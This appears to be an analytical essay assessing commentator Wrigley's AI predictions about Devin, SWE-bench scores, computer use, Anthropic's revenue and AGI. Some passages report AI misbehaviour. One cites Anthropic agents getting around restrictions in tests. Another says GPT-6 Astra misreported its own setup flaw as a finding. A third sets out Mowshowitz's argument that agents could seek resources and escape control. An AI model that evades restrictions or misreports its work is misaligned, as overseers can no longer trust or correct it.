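His lack of enthusiasm deserves more attention than his praise. In the example, the enthusiast doesn't praise 15 big steps and 140 ordinary releases, so a release without praise has about a 10% chance of being a big step, down from 30%. For the same reason, Wrigley is worth taking seriously when he calls o3-pro too slow for daily use or says computer use is not ready for production. He has no obvious tendency to exaggerate a model's faults.

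Nobody has worked out what percentage of new models impress Wrigley, and the quotations in Mowshowitz's newsletter can't settle it, because Mowshowitz chooses which posts to include. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, he says he includes the full mix of reactions he receives up to a certain number, then tries to be representative. That is a reasonable way to show what many people think of one model, but it doesn't fairly sample one person's views across many models. A shocked post is more quotable than one calling a model fine, so the newsletter may well show Wrigley at his most excited. To find the percentage, someone would have to list every major model and check what, if anything, he posted about each.

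## What does he expect AI to do in the next few years, and has he been right?

Wrigley's broadest prediction, that coding agents would keep improving, has come true. His forecasts for Anthropic's business aren't due until the end of 2026 or later, and his claim about economic value is too vague to test. He gives no date for AGI in his Opus 4.5 essay or in his quoted posts on Devin and Claude Code.

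### Devin and "assuming it won't improve"

The startup Cognition announced its coding agent Devin on 12 March 2024. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, presented it as a tireless teammate with its own command line, code editor and browser. Wrigley recorded himself using Devin for half an hour, which gave it far more chances to fail on camera than a two-minute company demo. Mowshowitz thought the recording didn't look cherry-picked, though Wrigley had chosen to post it. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also vouched for Devin, but he had invested in Cognition.

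Two of Wrigley's replies to commenters contain his early expectations. One commenter found Devin scary, was sure companies would use it instead of people, and wondered about a career in HR. Wrigley answered, "Learn to code! It makes using Devin even more useful."

As advice about a skill, this has held up well. Noam Brown could finish his poker program with coding agents only because he knew enough to catch their mistakes. But the commenter was asking about jobs, and a skill can become more useful while employers need fewer people who have it. If agents triple each programmer's output and companies want twice as much software, a third of programming jobs disappear, but if companies want four times as much, the number of jobs grows by a third. Mowshowitz expected agents to make coding more valuable until there were enough coders to meet demand or AI could work without one, which he thought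 was some way off.

The other reply was to a commenter named James, who imagined combining an agent with a much smarter model, asking it to "solve cold fusion" and walking away for six months. "Exactly," Wrigley wrote. "The mistake people make is assuming it won't improve." He added that even people in tech often made this mistake.

### What the benchmarks show

Cognition advertised a success rate of 13.86% for Devin, which comes from a benchmark called SWE-bench. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says that Devin resolved 79 of 570 problems from the benchmark. Mowshowitz's post treats the figure as the share of jobs Devin could do on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, although other people quoted in the post connect it with SWE-bench. Wu mentions that Devin could do Upwork jobs, but gives one example and no success rate.

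SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems reported in popular open-source Python projects. An AI system gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that all the tests pass. Cognition used a random quarter of the problems and gave Devin up to 45 minutes for each. It also removed later versions of the code so Devin couldn't copy the real fix.

The scoring is strict. One problem required a new option in every dataset a project offered. Devin added it to several but failed because it missed two. Some problems were also unfair. In one, passing the test required the exact wording of an error message, which a system could not have known without seeing the test.

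Later results mostly come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had checked for fairness. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a results page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the scores for Opus 4.5 and for the best model so far:

| System | Benchmark | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, with a search tool choosing the files | SWE-bench | 1.96% |
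| Claude 2, given the right files | SWE-bench | 4.80% |
| Devin, March 2024 | SWE-bench, random quarter | 13.86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 77% |
| Best model so far | SWE-bench Verified | 83% |

The fairer problems probably explain some of the rise from 14% to 77%, but not most of it. Other results suggest that progress has not slowed since then, even though the rise has been smaller. Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on Epoch AI's overall index when it came out, and now ranks 61st of 240. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored 5%, and the best score is now 100%. Rankings for coding can differ from the overall ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but behind it on software engineering,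 where Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

Wrigley was right that assuming no improvement was a mistake. The speed of improvement was harder to predict. One of Mowshowitz's readers bet at even odds that an agent would solve 80% of SWE-bench within six months of Devin, and lost. Bindu Reddy thought that fully automating software engineering was at least three to five years away. Mowshowitz agreed, but pointed out that this was not very long for someone starting a career. The early end of that range is March 2027. Wrigley gave neither a speed nor a date, so his prediction was safer than theirs but less useful to someone planning a career.

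### The disagreement over cold fusion

Cold fusion would be nuclear fusion at around room temperature, which might provide cheap energy. Wrigley thought James's comment described well where agents were heading. Mowshowitz agreed, and this worried him. He asked what else people could type into a terminal that could solve cold fusion, and thought there was a high chance that the results would leave no humans alive.

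There is a reasonable case for Wrigley's optimism, although he didn't make it in his reply. People suffer for lack of cures and cheap energy, and an agent that could do original research might help find them sooner. The company running the agent could refuse dangerous requests and shut down suspicious sessions. People could also use the agent for safety research, so better agents could reduce the danger as well as add to it.

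Mowshowitz argues that an agent could be dangerous even if it isn't malicious. An agent that can do six months of original physics without help can probably also do six months of work on a weapon. A company can refuse to help with that, but its refusals won't prevent it once somebody releases a similar model that anyone can download and run. Even a harmless request could go wrong. Devin's makers designed it to get around obstacles, and a much more capable agent that lacked computing power or access to a system might find its own way to get them. Agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

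Mowshowitz worried about the systems that would follow Devin, and he doubted anyone would bother to isolate them or limit them to narrow jobs. He stressed that he wasn't worried about Devin itself, which he didn't think could build its own successor.

They therefore agreed about where the technology was going, but differed over whether people could safely leave agents unattended. Mowshowitz has the better argument, because a person who leaves for six months can't notice that the agent has misunderstood the request or started doing something harmful. Anthropic's agents have already got around restrictions during ordinary tests, a small version of what he described. These incidents don't show that a catastrophe is likely, since the harm was minimal and people found out.

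James had imagined using GPT-5 or GPT-6, and GPT-6 now exists. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than a flaw in its own setup, so anyone who had left it to work unsupervised would have come back to a false result.

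Wrigley's views on AI risk are hard to establish. His essay on Opus 4.5 doesn't discuss catastrophes, regulation or a pause in AI development, and neither do his quoted replies about Devin. Mowshowitz called him a "maximum acceleration guy", but someone can be excited about agents and still want strict rules for them, so neither the label nor Wrigley's silence is evidence of what he thinks governments should do.

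### Unhobbling and the missing factor of ten

In the essay, Wrigley describes himself as "unhobblings-pilled". Unhobbling means getting more useful work from a model by removing practical limits on it, rather than by training a smarter one. He considers Opus 4.5 with the Claude Agent SDK the next major example. He also counts Claude Code's plan mode as an example, because it makes the same model perform better on complex tasks.

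The Devin results include two measured examples. Claude 2 solved more than twice as many problems when it received the right files, although the model hadn't changed. Cognition also gave Devin the final tests for a sample of 100 problems, and its success rate rose to 23%. Some of that gain may have come from tests giving away part of the answer, as with the error message. Still, programmers often write the test first, and an agent that can see it has a clear target.

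Wrigley goes much further, claiming that Opus 4.5 with a good harness could yield another tenfold increase in economic value. He calls this value "latent", meaning that builders have yet to extract it, so a lack of results in any given year can't prove him wrong.

To test the claim, a company could keep using Opus 4.5, improve only the harness, and see whether each employee finished ten times as much acceptable work within a year. If the model changed too, it might explain the gain. Most people who want the best results have probably moved on to newer models, so this test is unlikely to happen.

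Checking makes a tenfold productivity gain difficult to reach. If a task takes ten hours by hand and an agent drafts it in minutes, a person who spends two hours checking the draft and three hours fixing it gets twice as much done. Even if the draft needed no fixing, the two hours of checking would limit the gain to a factor of five. To reach ten, checking and fixing together can take only an hour. Wrigley's advice to trust agents more would reduce the checking time, but the gain is real only if the unchecked work is good.

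### Can agents do a research group's work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how much of its own work agents could do by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the verdict on automating Epoch's work as "not yet". Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and an employee would have had to revise or redo any of the work submitted.

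A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because the models may have passed the easier items, as Hong and colleagues point out. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to make a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer made a simple chart.

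In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

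These results count against a general factor of ten, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. They are weaker evidence about programming, where Wrigley has most of his experience and where the models did better. Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models learn to do it, the models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the work.

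Agents did much worse on freelance work, at least with older models. A reader of *We tried to automate Epoch* cites the Remote Labor Index, a test based on 240 real freelance projects. The best agent automated 2.5% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 automated 1.7%. GPT-5 came out more than a year after Devin, so Devin very likely could not have done 13.8% of Upwork jobs in March 2024.

### His forecasts for 2026

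In December 2025, Wrigley made three forecasts with at least a rough date. He expected 2026 to be a big year for computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. He called computer use "clearly the next major step for agents".

This one looks right, though "big" is a forgiving word. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the company gives these figures:

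| Model | Score | Approximate time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 40 minutes |

If we treat the scores as success rates, Sol takes about 114 minutes of agent time per success and Astra about 55. Halving the time from one model to the next is real progress. But the figures are OpenAI's own, the times come from simulations, and Astra still falls well short of a perfect score. It would be unwise to let Astra update customer records without checking them.

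The other two forecasts concern Anthropic. Wrigley writes that its revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past three years, from $1 million to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. The first increase is actually a hundredfold. This error matters little to his forecast, which depends more on the recent years, but it leaves only two tenfold increases in his figures, which are weak evidence of a trend.

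Another tenfold increase would bring Anthropic's revenue to $100 billion at the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he wasn't sure the pattern would continue, and Wrigley thought he was probably right to doubt it. Wrigley still expected revenue to be "much higher than everyone expects". He seems to have meant a figure below $100 billion but well above other people's forecasts. He doesn't name any of those forecasts, so anyone checking his prediction in January will have to compare the result with other people's predictions from December 2025.

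He also wrote that it "wouldn't surprise" him if Anthropic passed OpenAI in valuation by early 2027. People can say that about something they think has a 30% chance of happening, so he won't have been wrong if it doesn't happen. If it does, he deserves some credit for taking the possibility seriously. A probability would have made the forecast much more informative.

### Does he have an AGI timeline?

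Wrigley came closest to a statement about AGI in January 2026, when he called Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "agi for devs". He didn't define AGI there or predict when it would arrive. He may have meant that the agent could do most of a programmer's work, or only that using it felt like having AGI. Brown's trouble with the poker program counts against the first meaning.

Dean Ball, also quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly called Opus 4.5 in Claude Code "basically AGI" because anyone could now get custom software made fairly reliably. That is an important change, but an AI could bring it about without matching people at law, history or running an experiment.

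Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a clearer standard, under which an AI counts as AGI if it matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. In November 2026 he judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, with gaps in important areas. By that standard Opus 4.5, a much weaker model from a year earlier, was not AGI. Wrigley's phrase doesn't contradict this because he limited it to developers, so quoting him as saying that AGI arrived in 2025 would be a mistake.
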